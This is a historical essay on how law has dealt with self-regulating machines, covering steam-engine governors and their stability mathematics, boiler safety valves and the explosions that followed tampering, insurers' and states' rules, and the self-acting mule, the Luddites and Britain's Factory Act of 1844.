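# Historical precedents for regulating automatic control and self-regulating machines

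## Automatic control and the ways law reaches it

Automatic control means that a machine adjusts or stops a process without a person acting each time. The idea is ancient, but from the 1780s, as steam power spread, engineers built such devices into engines, spinning machines, boilers, trains, sea mines and eventually motor cars. The nineteenth-century word for them was "self-acting". Governments made some of these devices compulsory and restricted others. Workers fought a few, and many spread without any law about them.

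### Feedback

Much of automatic control relies on feedback, which means measuring a machine's output and using the measurement to correct its input. In the cistern of a flush toilet, for example, an arm joins a float to the inlet valve. When a flush lowers the water, the float sinks and opens the valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and gradually closes it. Nobody has to watch the level, even if the tank leaks slowly, because any fall in the water reopens the valve. *Out of Control*, a popular book on self-governing systems, traces this float to a water clock that the engineer Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Taking a Look Back at Control*, the float valve later went out of use along with the water clocks, and engineers reinvented it during the industrial revolution.

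*Out of Control* contrasts the float with a Chinese cart that carried a geared wooden figure, which pointed south whichever way the cart turned. The driver still had to look at the figure and correct the course, so the cart was not strictly automatic. This matters to lawmakers because the state can license or punish a driver but not a float, so any rule about the float has to bind the people who make it, install it, own it or tamper with it.

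Those people also choose the value that the device holds. In the early seventeenth century, the Dutch inventor Cornelius Drebbel built a furnace regulator in which a thermometer worked a valve in the flue. Screws on the regulator changed the temperature it held. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, identifies that adjustment with what engineers now call the set point. Much of the later legal trouble was about who could change such settings.

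### Holding a quantity steady

A governor regulates speed in roughly the way the float regulates water. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined it as the part of a machine that keeps the speed nearly uniform when the driving power or the resistance changes. In James Watt's version for the steam engine, spinning arms swing outward as the engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve.

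The word "nearly" matters, and Maxwell's equation shows why. Call the actual speed v, the intended speed V, the driving power P, the resistance R and the inertia of the machine M. Suppose the device adds a resistance F for every unit of speed above V. Then

M · dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V).

Once the speed settles, the left side is zero, which gives v = V + (P − R)/F. If the driving power rises and stays up, the machine runs permanently faster than before, though by much less than it would without the device. Maxwell called such regulators moderators and included Watt's among them. In his view, a true governor keeps increasing the resistance until the speed returns to V.

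Making the correction stronger causes other problems. Maxwell reported that one governor, adjusted to act more and more rapidly, ended in a "dancing motion" that jerked the main shaft. So a law that requires a governor does not guarantee a constant speed. Someone still has to specify how much speed error is acceptable, and under what load.

### Acting only at a limit

Some devices do nothing during normal operation. Boilers needed such a device because uncontrolled heating can raise the steam pressure until the vessel bursts, as Hult explains in *The Dangerous Steam Engine*.

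The simplest safety valve is a plug that sits in a hole in the boiler with a weight on top. Steam pushes up on the plug with a force equal to the pressure multiplied by the area of the hole. When that force exceeds the weight, the plug lifts and steam escapes until the pressure falls enough for the weight to push the plug back into place. High pressures would require an inconveniently heavy weight, so builders hung a smaller one on a lever, where its distance from the pivot multiplies its effect.

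University of South Florida's *Lever Safety Valve* reproduces a worked example from 1891. The valve has an area of 4 square inches, weighs 4 lb, presses on the lever 3 inches from the pivot, and should open at 120 lb per square inch. Steam at that pressure pushes the valve up with a force of 480 lb. Subtracting the valve's weight leaves 476 lb, which has a turning effect on the lever of 476 × 3 = 1,428 inch-pounds. The lever weighs 6 lb and its centre of gravity is 7 inches from the pivot, so its weight counters 42 inch-pounds. A 50 lb weight has to counter the remaining 1,386 inch-pounds, so it sits about 27.7 inches from the pivot.

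Hanging a second 50 lb weight beside the first keeps the valve shut until the pressure reaches about 235 lb per square inch, almost twice the intended limit. Each extra pound there raises the opening pressure by about 2.3 lb per square inch. Nothing looks broken, and the engine gives more power, so enginemen were tempted to add weight. Wedging or tying the lever down is worse, because the valve then won't open at any pressure.

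In September 1803, the boiler of a high-pressure engine designed by the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick burst at Greenwich. According to his letter, printed in F. Trevithick's *Life of Richard Trevithick*, the boy in charge had left the engine to a labourer while he went to catch eels in the foundations. A spanner was holding down the valve lever. The labourer saw the engine running too fast and stopped it, but left the spanner in place, and the boiler burst shortly afterwards. The explosion killed three men on the spot, fatally injured a fourth, and threw one piece of cast iron, weighing about 5 hundredweight (250 kg), 125 yards. *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024), by a local historian, gives much the same account, but with a bent piece of timber instead of the spanner.

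It also quotes *The Times*'s lesson that engineers should build safety valves so that "common workmen cannot stop them at their pleasure". Trevithick's competitors, Boulton and Watt, spread the claim that high-pressure steam was too risky to leave to careless enginemen. Both remarks served a commercial rivalry, but they also set out two different remedies, changing the device or keeping the dangerous machine away from the people who would run it.

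Trevithick changed the device, promising two valves in future and a pressure gauge whose mercury would blow out and release the steam if a valve stuck. F. Trevithick also quotes a description of two further safeguards: a valve enclosed so that nobody could add to its load, and a lead plug in the boiler wall, placed so that the boiler could not run dry without exposing it.

This second safeguard is the fusible plug, a piece of soft metal or alloy that water normally keeps cool. If the water falls too low, the plug overheats and melts, and steam rushes out through the hole. In later locomotives the hole was too small to lower the pressure much, and the jet of steam served mainly to warn the crew.

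A boiler owner could comply with a rule requiring fusible plugs and still have no working plug. French law already required fusible alloys in steamboat boilers when the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, tested them in the 1830s. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, making it less reliable. The institute's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube that shielded it from the pressure but still let heat reach it. Almost a century later, American government researchers found used plugs so encrusted and oxidised that they would not have melted below 2,000 °F.

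### Acting on a trigger

A contact mine explodes when a ship strikes it, whether that ship is a warship or a fishing boat. It acts once and irreversibly, and it neither keeps a machine steady nor protects one from its own excesses. The worry with a mine is mostly that it will act on the wrong ship or after the war is over, whereas the usual worry with a safety valve is that it will fail to act.

The self-acting mule, a spinning machine that performs its whole cycle without the spinner's hands, fits none of these descriptions well. The dispute over it was more about labour than danger.

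### Failure and override

A device is fail-safe if its own failure leaves the machine in a safe state. Most early boiler fittings were not fail-safe. A stuck valve or a plug covered in scale gives no sign that it has failed, and the fire keeps burning. The safe state is also not always obvious. The Greenwich labourer shut off an engine that was running too fast, as most people would. The engine then stopped using steam, and because the fire was still lit and the valve was fastened, the steam had nowhere to go.

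An override lets a person suspend or defeat an automatic device. The spanner was a crude one. Some overrides are legitimate. Early enginemen regarded the safety valve as an ordinary control, and using it to adjust a locomotive's working pressure remained accepted practice into the 1850s. There must also be a way to release a brake that applies itself without good reason, or the train cannot move.

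The usual compromise on boilers was two valves, one that the engineman could adjust and one locked in a box. A valve that nobody could touch might stick without anyone knowing, so careful builders left a handle outside the box that let the engineman check that the valve still moved but not load it further. In the 1850s the locomotive engineer John Ramsbottom found a neater solution, coupling two valves to one spring so that forcing one down eased the pressure on the other. His design was harder to assemble correctly, and a wrongly assembled one caused a fatal explosion at Cardiff in 1909.

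### The legal tools

Eight tools recur in the history of these devices:

- Design standard: a rule that says how a machine must be built, such as a requirement for two safety valves with one locked.
- Performance standard: a rule that says what a machine must do and leaves the design open.
- Inspection: repeated checks of machines in use, by the state or by a private body.
- Operator licence: permission to run a machine, which the authority grants only to people it judges competent.
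- Liability: a duty to pay for the harm that a machine has done.
- Insurance: a contract that moves the cost of accidents to an insurer, who then has reason to inspect the machine or refuse to cover it.
- Accident inquiry: an official investigation into the cause of an accident, with or without the power to order a remedy.
- Prohibition: a ban on a device, or on one way of using it.

Lawmakers often combined these approaches. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) summarises the American Steamboat Act of 1852 as reforming the corps of engineers, introducing new safety devices and creating an inspection service. The combination makes sense given how these devices fail. A design standard is easy to enforce at installation, when an official can see whether there is a second valve. It does not ensure that the valve still works five years later, so an inspector has to check. Nor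 does it control what the crew does with the other valve between inspections. A performance standard leaves engineers free to find a better design, but someone has to test whether the machine meets it.

Rules about automatic devices are also of two opposite kinds. Some require the device because lawmakers expect it to be more dependable than a tired or reckless person. Most rules for boilers and train brakes are of this kind, and they tend to prohibit tampering as well. As early as 1817, a British parliamentary committee proposed requiring two safety valves on steamboat boilers and penalizing anyone who loaded the valves beyond a fixed limit.

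Other rules restrain the device because it acts where a person should decide. The clearest example is the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, whose text the U.S. Department of State publishes. According to its preamble, banning automatic contact mines was impossible at the time, so the convention limits their use. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, which is a performance standard. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, which in effect requires a fail-safe. The convention also prohibits laying automatic contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping.

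A law that requires a device and a law that restricts one may both specify the mechanism in detail, but they need different evidence. Supporters of a requirement have to show that the device does better than the people it replaces or backs up, even when someone has tampered with it, for example by hanging an extra weight on a safety valve. The case for a restriction depends on who gets hurt when the device works exactly as its makers intended.

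### How the eight cases were chosen

The cases that follow are the steam-engine governor, the self-acting mule, steamboat boilers in the United States, factory boilers in France and Britain, self-applying train brakes in Britain, automatic train control in the United States, naval contact mines, and speed governors for cars. Each centres on a self-acting device and has a documented dispute or rule and an outcome historians can trace.

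Those criteria bias the selection. Explosions and strikes leave many records, while a regulator that worked for fifty years without incident leaves almost none, so the eight cases cannot show how often automatic devices caused trouble or needed a law. They also cannot show how often any of the legal tools succeeded. When deaths fell after a statute, metal and workmanship may have been improving over the same years, and there is rarely a similar place without the statute to compare. The cases are also not independent. Two concern boilers and two concern railways, and knowledge crossed borders, as when the Franklin Institute tested the alloys that French law required. Nearly all the evidence comes from Britain, France and the United States, so it is unclear how the same rules would have worked in states with weaker courts or fewer engineers.

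## The steam-engine governor

The governor came from flour milling. Millstones tend to move apart as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, so British millwrights built devices called lift-tenters that pressed the stones together harder as the speed rose. *The Origins of Feedback Control* (Mayr, 1970) traces the development from these devices to the steam engine. In 1745 Edmund Lee patented windmill sails that a strong wind could tilt back against a counterweight. Mayr does not count these as feedback because they responded to the force of the wind rather than the speed of the mill. Thomas Mead's 1787 patent used centrifugal pendulums to measure speed. These were weights on hinged arms that swung outward as their shaft spun faster. One set worked the lift-tenter, and another reduced the area of the sails when the mill ran too fast.

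Matthew Boulton and James Watt were then building the Albion Mill in London to show what Watt's new rotary engine could do. To supervise it, they had hired John Rennie, a 23-year-old who had just finished an apprenticeship with a Scottish millwright. When Boulton visited in May 1788, he found a lift-tenter there, presumably Rennie's work, and sent Watt an enthusiastic description. By November Watt and his colleagues had designed a version for the steam engine, and around the end of the year they fitted the first one to an engine at Boulton's factory in Birmingham. According to the Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*, that engine drove 43 metal-polishing machines for 70 years.

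Boulton and Watt did not patent the governor. Watt thought of it as an old device in a new use, and, as Bissell notes, Mead had essentially patented it already. The firm tried secrecy instead and asked its first customers to keep the governor out of public view, which was difficult because it spun conspicuously on top of the engine. The first copy appeared in 1793, and governors spread throughout England over the next ten years.

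Neither historian mentions a law in describing that spread. Mill owners had their own reasons to want a governor, since without one an attendant had to work the steam valve by hand all day. In chapter 3 of *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage wrote that a steady speed was essential both to what machinery achieved and to how long it lasted, and he gave the governor as his first example.

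### How the balls set the speed

Each arm of Watt's governor carries a ball and hangs from a vertical spindle that the engine turns. The balls rise as they swing outward, and levers transmit that movement to the steam valve.

The height of the balls depends only on the speed. Let h be the vertical distance from the pivot down to the balls, r the radius of the circle in which they move, m the mass of one ball and ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. The arm has to hold the ball up against its weight, mg, and also pull it inward with a force of mω²r to keep it moving in a circle. Because the arm pulls along its own length, the ratio of the inward force to the upward force equals r/h. So mω²r/mg = r/h, which gives

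h = g/ω².

At 60 turns a minute, ω is 6.28 radians per second and the balls hang about 25 cm below the pivot. At 66 turns a minute, they hang about 21 cm below. Heavier balls settle at the same height because the mass cancels out, but they move the valve with more force.

The formula also shows that the balls of the simple governor respond less to a change in speed when the governor runs faster. At 120 turns a minute they hang only 6 cm below the pivot, and a 10 per cent rise in speed lifts them by about 1 cm, compared with 4 cm at the lower speed. Later builders added springs, which allowed governors to be smaller and run faster.

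A governor's levers might hold the steam valve fully open when the balls are at 25 cm and shut it when they reach 21 cm. Under full load the engine needs the valve fully open, so it has to run at 60 turns a minute. If half the load comes off and the engine needs the valve only half open, the balls must sit midway between the two heights, which happens at about 63 turns a minute. The governor cannot hold 60 under both loads because each valve position corresponds to one ball height, and each ball height to one speed. This linkage causes the lasting error described by Maxwell's equation for what he called a moderator. An engine set to run at the correct speed under a light load will run too slowly when the whole mill is at work.

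A more sensitive governor reduces the sag in speed. If the levers take the valve from open to shut between 60 and 60.6 turns a minute, the sag shrinks to 1 per cent. The balls then travel only 5 mm over that range, so a tiny change of speed moves the valve a long way.

### Hunting

A governor can make an engine's speed swing above and below the intended speed because neither the governor nor the engine responds at once. Engineers called this hunting. When a mill sheds part of its load, the engine speeds up and the balls begin to rise, but they have inertia, and the flywheel keeps the engine turning fast after the steam has dropped. By the time the speed is right again, the valve has closed too far. The engine then slows past the intended speed, the balls fall late, and the valve opens too far. These swings shrink with a gentle governor but can grow with an over-sensitive one. Builders could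 make governors that held an engine within 1 per cent of its intended speed, but these were liable to hunt where the flywheel was light and the load changed suddenly.

Bissell lists friction in the mechanism as a cause of hunting, since a sticky joint does not move until the engine's speed is far from its set value, and then moves too much. A liquid, by contrast, resists motion smoothly, in proportion to how fast the part moves, and tends to reduce the swings in engine speed.

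Some inventors tried to eliminate the speed error. William Siemens's chronometric governor used differential gearing to keep moving the valve as long as any error remained. Other designs meant to hold the speed perfectly constant used linkages and were often unstable.

### Maxwell's condition

Scientists had the same problem with their instruments. In 1840 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, analysed a mechanism that kept a telescope pointing at a star as the Earth turned, and showed that it could become unstable. Maxwell began studying governors because of an electrical experiment that needed a coil to spin at constant speed.

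Maxwell asked what happens to a small disturbance in a machine that is running steadily. The disturbance may grow or die away without oscillating, or it may oscillate with growing or shrinking swings. In a good governor, it must die away. From the equations of motion for the machine and governor together, Maxwell found that each part of the disturbance varies as e^(nt), where t is time and n is a root of an algebraic equation. A pair of complex roots, a ± ib, produces an oscillation that varies as e^(at)·cos(bt). The oscillation shrinks if a is negative, but if a is positive it grows until the governor hits the end of its travel. Every root must therefore have a negative real part for the whole disturbance to die away.

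For a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built, in which a loose wheel applied a brake, the condition works out as

(F/M + Y/B)·Y > G.

M is the machine's inertia and B is the wheel's. F is the force on the wheel for each unit of speed error, G is the braking that each unit of the wheel's movement produces, and Y is the viscous drag on the wheel. Increasing G makes the governor more powerful but eventually violates the condition. Increasing Y restores it, and Maxwell recommended doing so by hanging a weight from the wheel in a viscous liquid. He observed that inventors generally attended only to the way a governor was meant to act and overlooked its other motions.

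A simpler equation, which is not Maxwell's own, shows the trade-off in numbers. Imagine that the engine, the balls and the valve each respond with the same lag, and let the gain K stand for how strongly the governor corrects a given error. The roots then come from

s³ + 3s² + 3s + (1 + K) = 0.

The left side equals (s + 1)³ + K. One root is real and always negative. The other two form a complex pair whose real part, −1 + ∛K/2, is negative only when K is below 8. After a lasting change of load, a stable governor of this kind reduces the speed error to 1/(1 + K) of what it would be without the governor.

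| Gain K | Size of each swing compared with the last | Speed error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | one half |
| 7 | 85% | one eighth |
| 8 | 100%, so the swings never die away | the speed never settles |
| 27 | 335% | the speed never settles |

In this example, adjusting K cannot reduce the error below one ninth. Reducing it further requires changing the machine, for instance by adding drag in the right place or making one part respond much faster than the others.

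Maxwell could not fully solve the problem for equations above the third degree and hoped that mathematicians would take it up. Cambridge made dynamical stability the subject of its Adams Prize for 1875, with Maxwell as one of the examiners. Edward Routh won with a general criterion for stability.

In St Petersburg, Ivan Vyshnegradskii worked on the arrangement that engine builders actually used, a steam engine with a centrifugal governor. The Science Bookstore's *An early and significant paper in the history of information theory* (2012) describes his paper of 1876. He did not know of Maxwell's or Routh's work. Leaving friction in the joints out of account, he reduced the problem to

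φ³ + xφ² + yφ + 1 = 0,

where x and y are two numbers that depend on the properties of the engine and the governor. The engine settles if both are positive and their product exceeds 1. (The example above, rewritten in this form, has xy = 9/(1 + K), which gives the same limit of 8.) A designer could therefore calculate x and y, mark the point on Vyshnegradskii's diagram, and see whether the engine would hunt and in what manner it would recover from a disturbance. The diagram could not promise a steady engine, though, because he had left out the friction that could itself cause hunting.

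Few engineers of the time did such calculations. According to Bissell, by 1900 they had effective governors for a range of uses and several graphical methods for designing them, but those methods dealt with steady running. An exception was Aurel Stodola in Zurich, who applied Vyshnegradskii's method to a water turbine in 1893. A realistic model of the turbine needed a seventh-degree equation, so Stodola took the problem to a colleague, Adolf Hurwitz, who found a criterion equivalent to Routh's.

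### Burst flywheels

Hunting was mostly a nuisance, but a governor that stopped working altogether could destroy the building. In many engines a belt drove the governor, and if the belt broke, the balls stopped turning and dropped. In normal running the balls dropped when the engine slowed, and this opened the valve to admit more steam, so a broken belt opened the valve fully. The simple governor was therefore the opposite of fail-safe, and it was most dangerous when the engine had little load to hold it back.

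The flywheel, the heavy wheel that evens out the engine's motion within each turn, was usually the part that broke. The stress in a spinning rim is proportional to the density of the metal and the square of the rim's speed. Thickening the rim does not help, because the extra metal increases the load as much as the strength. *Engine Fly-Wheels* (Waikato Times, 1921) summarised a report to Parliament in which New Zealand's machinery inspectors explained this to steam users. The inspectors named defective governors or valve gear as the most common cause of bursts, and warned that doubling the normal speed quadruples the stress. They advised that a wheel cast in one piece should not exceed a rim speed of a mile a minute, and that jointed wheels should run slower because some joints were only a quarter as strong as the solid rim.

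American Machinist (1996) retells one such accident from its issue of July 1896. At midnight, a flywheel 24 feet across and weighing 50,000 lb burst at a wire mill in Cleveland. Almost at the same moment, all the electric wires in the plant broke, leaving everyone in darkness. Investigators found that the engine had been running faster than normal, which put a heavy stress on the governor belt. Even at the wheel's normal speed of 75 turns a minute, its rim moved at about 1.07 miles a minute, a little above the New Zealand inspectors' limit.

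### Who required governors

Insurers took an interest before most officials did, judging by the surviving rules. *Work of Flywheel Expert*, an undated article in Leslie's Magazine, reports that only one company sold flywheel insurance, because only one man, a former engineering professor, knew how to write it. He allowed solid iron wheels a rim speed of a mile a minute, about a third of the speed at which they burst. Since stress rises with the square of speed, this limited the stress to about a ninth of the bursting level. The insurer set a maximum number of turns a minute and based the premium on the size of the wheel. Power Magazine (1905) reports that the Tennessee Fiber Company lost nothing when its engine wrecked itself, because the Fidelity and Casualty Company of New York promptly reimbursed it.

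By 1914 the leading American workmen's compensation insurers had a joint rulebook, *Rules, Requirements and Universal Safety Standards* (Hansen, 1914). It sets out three requirements for controlling the speed of a steam engine. The engine must have an efficient governor. It must stop if the load comes off and the governor fails to act. It must also have a separate automatic stop that works at a speed limit, with stopping points around the plant. The owner must test this stop periodically and record the tests.

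The insurers could not prosecute anyone, but their inspectors graded each workplace, and safer employers paid lower rates. Owners could submit other arrangements for approval, which left some room for new designs. The rulebook defined a governor as a device that controls the engine's speed at all times under varied load, but it set no numerical limit on how much the speed could vary. An engine that slowed by 10 per cent could arguably have passed. This vagueness was sensible because the insurers mainly feared a runaway engine, and the separate stop guarded against that without anyone having to define a good governor.

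Some American states now have similar rules with the force of law. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *§3511. Governor* requires an effective governor on every engine without a manual throttle, unless the load limits the engine's speed or the engine cannot reach an excessive speed. If a belt, rope or chain drives the governor, a safety device must stop the engine when that drive breaks. The state's next rule, *§3512. Valve Gears*, repeats the insurers' requirement about a failed governor almost word for word, including the remark that a broken-belt stop is sufficient for certain engines. It is unclear which text borrowed from the other, but at least one insurer took part in the state's rule-making. A history by the department lists the Fidelity and Casualty Company among the members of a committee that worked on the state's boiler safety orders in 1916.

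Pennsylvania's equivalent, *Section 29.181* of the state code, also requires a governor, and a flyball governor must shut off the steam if it malfunctions. The section requires the separate speed-limit device only on engines of 300 horsepower or more, whereas the insurers had asked for one on every steam engine.

Other laws applied to the person in charge. California Labor Code section 7770 makes it a felony for an attendant, wilfully or through ignorance or gross neglect, to let so much steam build up that it bursts a boiler or engine. In discussing flywheels, the New Zealand inspectors advised owners to keep governors in first-class order.

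No known statute in Britain, where the governor began, required one on a mill engine. This is weak evidence that none existed, because Mayr and Bissell wrote histories of engineering and may have missed a requirement in the Factory Acts or in factory inspectors' reports. Governors were common in England by about 1803, more than a century before the American insurers' rulebook. The later rules dealt with what happened when a governor failed, but nobody can say how well they worked without counts of burst flywheels before and after.

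### Mayr's thesis

Mayr found it curious that the feedback devices of the early industrial revolution came from Britain. Even Drebbel, who was Dutch, and Denis Papin, the French inventor of the safety valve, presented their inventions while working in England. Mayr's book *Authority, Liberty and Automatic Machinery in Early Modern Europe* (1986) offers a cultural explanation. In *Politics and Pendula*, a review of the book, Cosma Shalizi explains that it rests on a distinction between automatic machines that follow a fixed programme regardless of their surroundings, such as clocks and player pianos, and those that use feedback.

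Mayr argues that Continental thinkers took as their image of order the clock, in which one mainspring drives everything and each part does as its maker arranged, while the English were more drawn to systems that keep their own balance. The publisher's summary of *Authority, Liberty and Automatic Machinery in Early Modern Europe*, in Standaard Boekhandel's listing, connects the safety valve with the theories of Isaac Newton and Adam Smith. Smith's account of prices has the form of a feedback loop. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, which attracts more producers, and their output brings the price down again without anyone directing it. On this view, a society that trusted markets and balanced constitutions was also more willing to build and trust self-regulating machines.

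Mayr's own article contains evidence against the apparent backwardness of the Continent. Ivan Polzunov designed a float valve for steam boilers in Russia in the 1760s. In 1783, five years before Watt's governor, a Parisian inventor named Bonnemain patented a temperature regulator with a true feedback loop, which he used to hatch chickens for the royal court and the Paris markets. He refused to publish the details until he was over 80, so the Continent may appear backward partly because he kept his design secret.

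A plainer explanation is that Britain had rotary steam engines and a strong tradition of millwork, and people tend to invent regulators where they have machines that need regulating. The governor's history fits this well, since it passed from flour mills to Boulton and Watt through a young millwright and a factory visit, with no sign that political ideas played a part. The float valve fits less well, because its reappearance in English domestic cisterns by 1746 owed nothing to steam. Mayr's idea of a general British taste for such devices is more useful there. Settling the matter would require comparing places with similar machinery but different politics, and eighteenth-century Europe offers few such places. The parallel between Smith's markets and Watt's governor is real, but it does not show that one influenced the other.

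The general idea of feedback arrived much later than the devices. According to Mayr, radio engineers coined the word "feedback" around the beginning of the twentieth century, and in the 1930s biologists and economists began to notice that their subjects behaved like engineers' control systems. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication in machines and animals "cybernetics". He took the name from *kybernetes*, the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the source, through Latin, of the English word "governor". Wiener chose it partly to honour Maxwell's paper, which most readers had found too difficult and engineers had largely overlooked for eighty years.

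## The self-acting mule and machine breaking

The spread of the governor, which took over the tedious job of working a steam valve, caused little recorded dispute. Mill owners asked for the self-acting mule, which took over the hardest part of a cotton spinner's work, because they hoped it would weaken the spinners' unions. No known law dealt with the mule's effect on spinners' jobs, though Parliament did pass laws to protect knitting frames from attack in 1812 and textile workers from injury by moving machinery in 1844.

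### The motions a spinner controlled

Spinning turns a loose rope of fibres, called a roving, into yarn by stretching and twisting it. Samuel Crompton's mule, invented in the late 1770s, did this to dozens of threads at once and later to hundreds. Rollers fed out the rovings while a carriage of turning spindles moved about five feet away, stretching and twisting the fibres. As the carriage came back, the spindles wound the new yarn into cone-shaped packages called cops.

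Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite estimates that spinning 100 lb of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours on Crompton's first mules, and 300 hours by about 1795 on mules partly driven by water or steam.

Power drove only part of the cycle. At the end of each outward run, the spinner turned the spindles backwards to free the few coils of yarn near their tips. He then pushed the carriage in, lowering a wire with one hand to guide the yarn onto the cop and turning the spindles with the other. The difficulty was matching the speed of the spindles to that of the carriage. On a cop one inch across at its widest part and a quarter of an inch at its tip, one turn of the spindle takes up about 3.1 inches of yarn at the wide part but only 0.8 inches at the tip, so if the carriage returns steadily, the spindles have to turn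 four times as fast at the tip. The yarn went slack and snarled if it wound too slowly, and broke if it wound too fast. The spinner judged the speeds by feel, for hundreds of threads at once.

Richard Roberts, a Welsh engineer working in Manchester, patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. Levers and cams reversed the spindles and moved the guide wire, and a sloping plate set the wire's path to give the cop the right shape. In the 1830 version, a pivoting arm called the quadrant varied the speed of the spindles as the carriage ran in.

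The self-acting mule mostly followed a fixed programme, unlike a governor. It did not measure the yarn, so it kept running when a thread broke, and on the early machines the attendant had to reset the quadrant by hand as the cop grew. Even in the 1920s, a mule with 1,200 spindles had five or six breaks a minute. Assistants called piecers had 15 to 20 seconds to rejoin each thread while the carriage moved. The attendant, now called a minder, tuned each mule so much that no two worked quite alike.

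### Ure's prediction

The best-known account of why Roberts built the machine comes from Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the mills and published an enthusiastic book about them in 1835. According to Ure, strikes at Hyde, Stalybridge and nearby towns made several owners afraid of losing their trade to France, Belgium and the United States. They asked the Manchester machine makers Sharp and Co. to have Roberts, a partner in the firm, develop a mule that needed no spinner. Roberts knew little about spinning machines but had a working mule within months. His partners reportedly spent £12,000 perfecting it, and by the end of 1834 more than 60 mills were running between 300,000 and 400,000 self-acting spindles.

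Workers called the self-acting mule the Iron Man. Ure concluded that when owners of capital use science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". He also predicted, in a passage that Fordham University reproduces, that the machine would let owners discharge most of the men and keep adolescents and children.

Ure had some evidence. At one Stockport mill, six youths on 14 shillings a week and two young boys ran six self-actors, when a good mule spinner earned 35 to 40 shillings. Another owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by dismissing nearly forty men who earned about 25 shillings each. But forty men at 25 shillings cost £50, so the estimate apparently leaves out the wages of whoever would mind the new machines.

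These were owners' estimates for a machine only a few years old, reported by a writer who detested unions. Ure's book also contains a hint that the prediction might fail. A manufacturer of fine yarn told him that a moderate saving in wages mattered little compared with a contented workforce, and that high pay secured the best work. Owners were already reducing the number of spinners with longer hand-operated mules, which let one man run 1,500 to 2,000 spindles and displaced one or two of his colleagues.

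### What happened to the spinners

The economic historian William Lazonick tested Ure's claim in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) and found that it largely did not hold in Lancashire, where men kept the job. A minder ran a pair of self-actors with two piecers, whom he supervised and paid out of his own piece-rate earnings. This suited the owners, many of whom ran small, fiercely competing firms, because the minder recruited the piecers and kept them working. Lazonick argues that the machine did reduce the skill that spinning required, but that the minders kept their position through their authority over the piecers and, later, through strong unions.

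In a 1986 article in *Social History*, Mary Freifeld disputed the claim about skill, arguing that the early self-actors still needed an experienced spinner to adjust the winding, so "self-acting" was partly a misnomer. The hand-set quadrant supports her argument. Both explanations could be true, since a spinner who could adjust the machine was also well placed to run the team around it.

*The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, a study of the manufacturer Samuel Oldknow's records from 1788 to 1792, found that men had come to dominate mule spinning mainly because it required strength. The self-actor removed that reason by pushing its own carriage, yet men in Lancashire went on minding mules into the twentieth century. In Glasgow, where employers defeated the spinners' union in the strike of 1837, women did mind self-actors. This difference suggests that bargaining power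 mattered at least as much as the machine in determining who did the work.

Ure also misjudged the speed of change. Mills adopted the self-actor first for coarse yarn, and in the 1890s some still spun the finest yarn on hand-operated mules. The machine did not destroy the unions either. Cotton spinners formed a national union in 1870, and the preface to *A History of Factory Legislation* describes a trade in which union officials and employers' officials jointly enforced common rules. The piecers did less well. There were two of them to every minder, so most could not expect to get their own pair of mules.

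### The Luddites and the law of 1812

The Luddites, who attacked textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, came before the self-actor, and most of what they broke was not automatic. In Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties they smashed stocking frames, which a knitter worked by hand and foot and which had existed for more than two centuries. The knitters objected to low rates, untrained labour and the way employers used some of the frames, especially wide ones that produced cheap cloth for cutting up into inferior stockings. In Yorkshire the Luddites attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth. Lancashire crowds did attack mills with power looms, but the country had only about 2,400 such looms in 1813, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers.

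Parliament responded in 1812 by making it a capital offence to destroy a stocking or lace frame. The Act placed no duty on the people who owned or used the frames, and it did not limit the frames' width, their number or the goods made on them. That summer the Commons passed a separate bill, promoted by the knitters, to regulate abuses in their trade, but the Lords rejected it. In the woollen trade, Parliament had already repealed a sixteenth-century ban on the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap on cloth. The repeal came in 1809, after workers had tried to have the ban enforced.

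It is hard to say how much the death penalty deterred anyone, because the authorities also sent thousands of soldiers to the affected districts. In addition, the seventeen Luddites hanged at York in January 1813 were convicted under other laws, for murder, robbery and an attack on a mill.

### The Factory Act of 1844

Parliament regulated self-acting machines in 1844 because they injured workers. UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* calls the 1844 Act in effect Britain's first health and safety act, and says it required secure fencing around all dangerous machinery, with a criminal penalty for failure. The official notice that hung in every factory, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces, specified fencing for flywheels, every part of a steam engine or water wheel, hoists, and the shafts, wheels, drums and pulleys that carried power to the machines. Nobody could remove the guards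 while these parts were moving. "Securely fenced" is close to a performance standard, since an owner could use any guard that worked.

The Act also barred children and young persons, meaning anyone under 18, from working between the fixed and moving parts of a self-acting machine while it was moving under power. On a mule, this is the gap between the rollers and the carriage, where boys went in to clean out the fluff that collected. A spinner pushing a hand mule could stop if something was in the way, but the carriage of a self-actor returned regardless, and some boys were crushed to death. The rule required no change to the machine, and adults could still enter the gap.

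The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* let inspectors enter any part of a factory, by day or night, whenever anyone was working there, and question people alone. It also took away their power to act as magistrates, so they had to persuade a magistrate instead. Parliament evidently knew that magistrates could have a conflict of interest, because the Act barred any magistrate who occupied a factory, or whose father, son or brother did, from countersigning a child's certificate of age.

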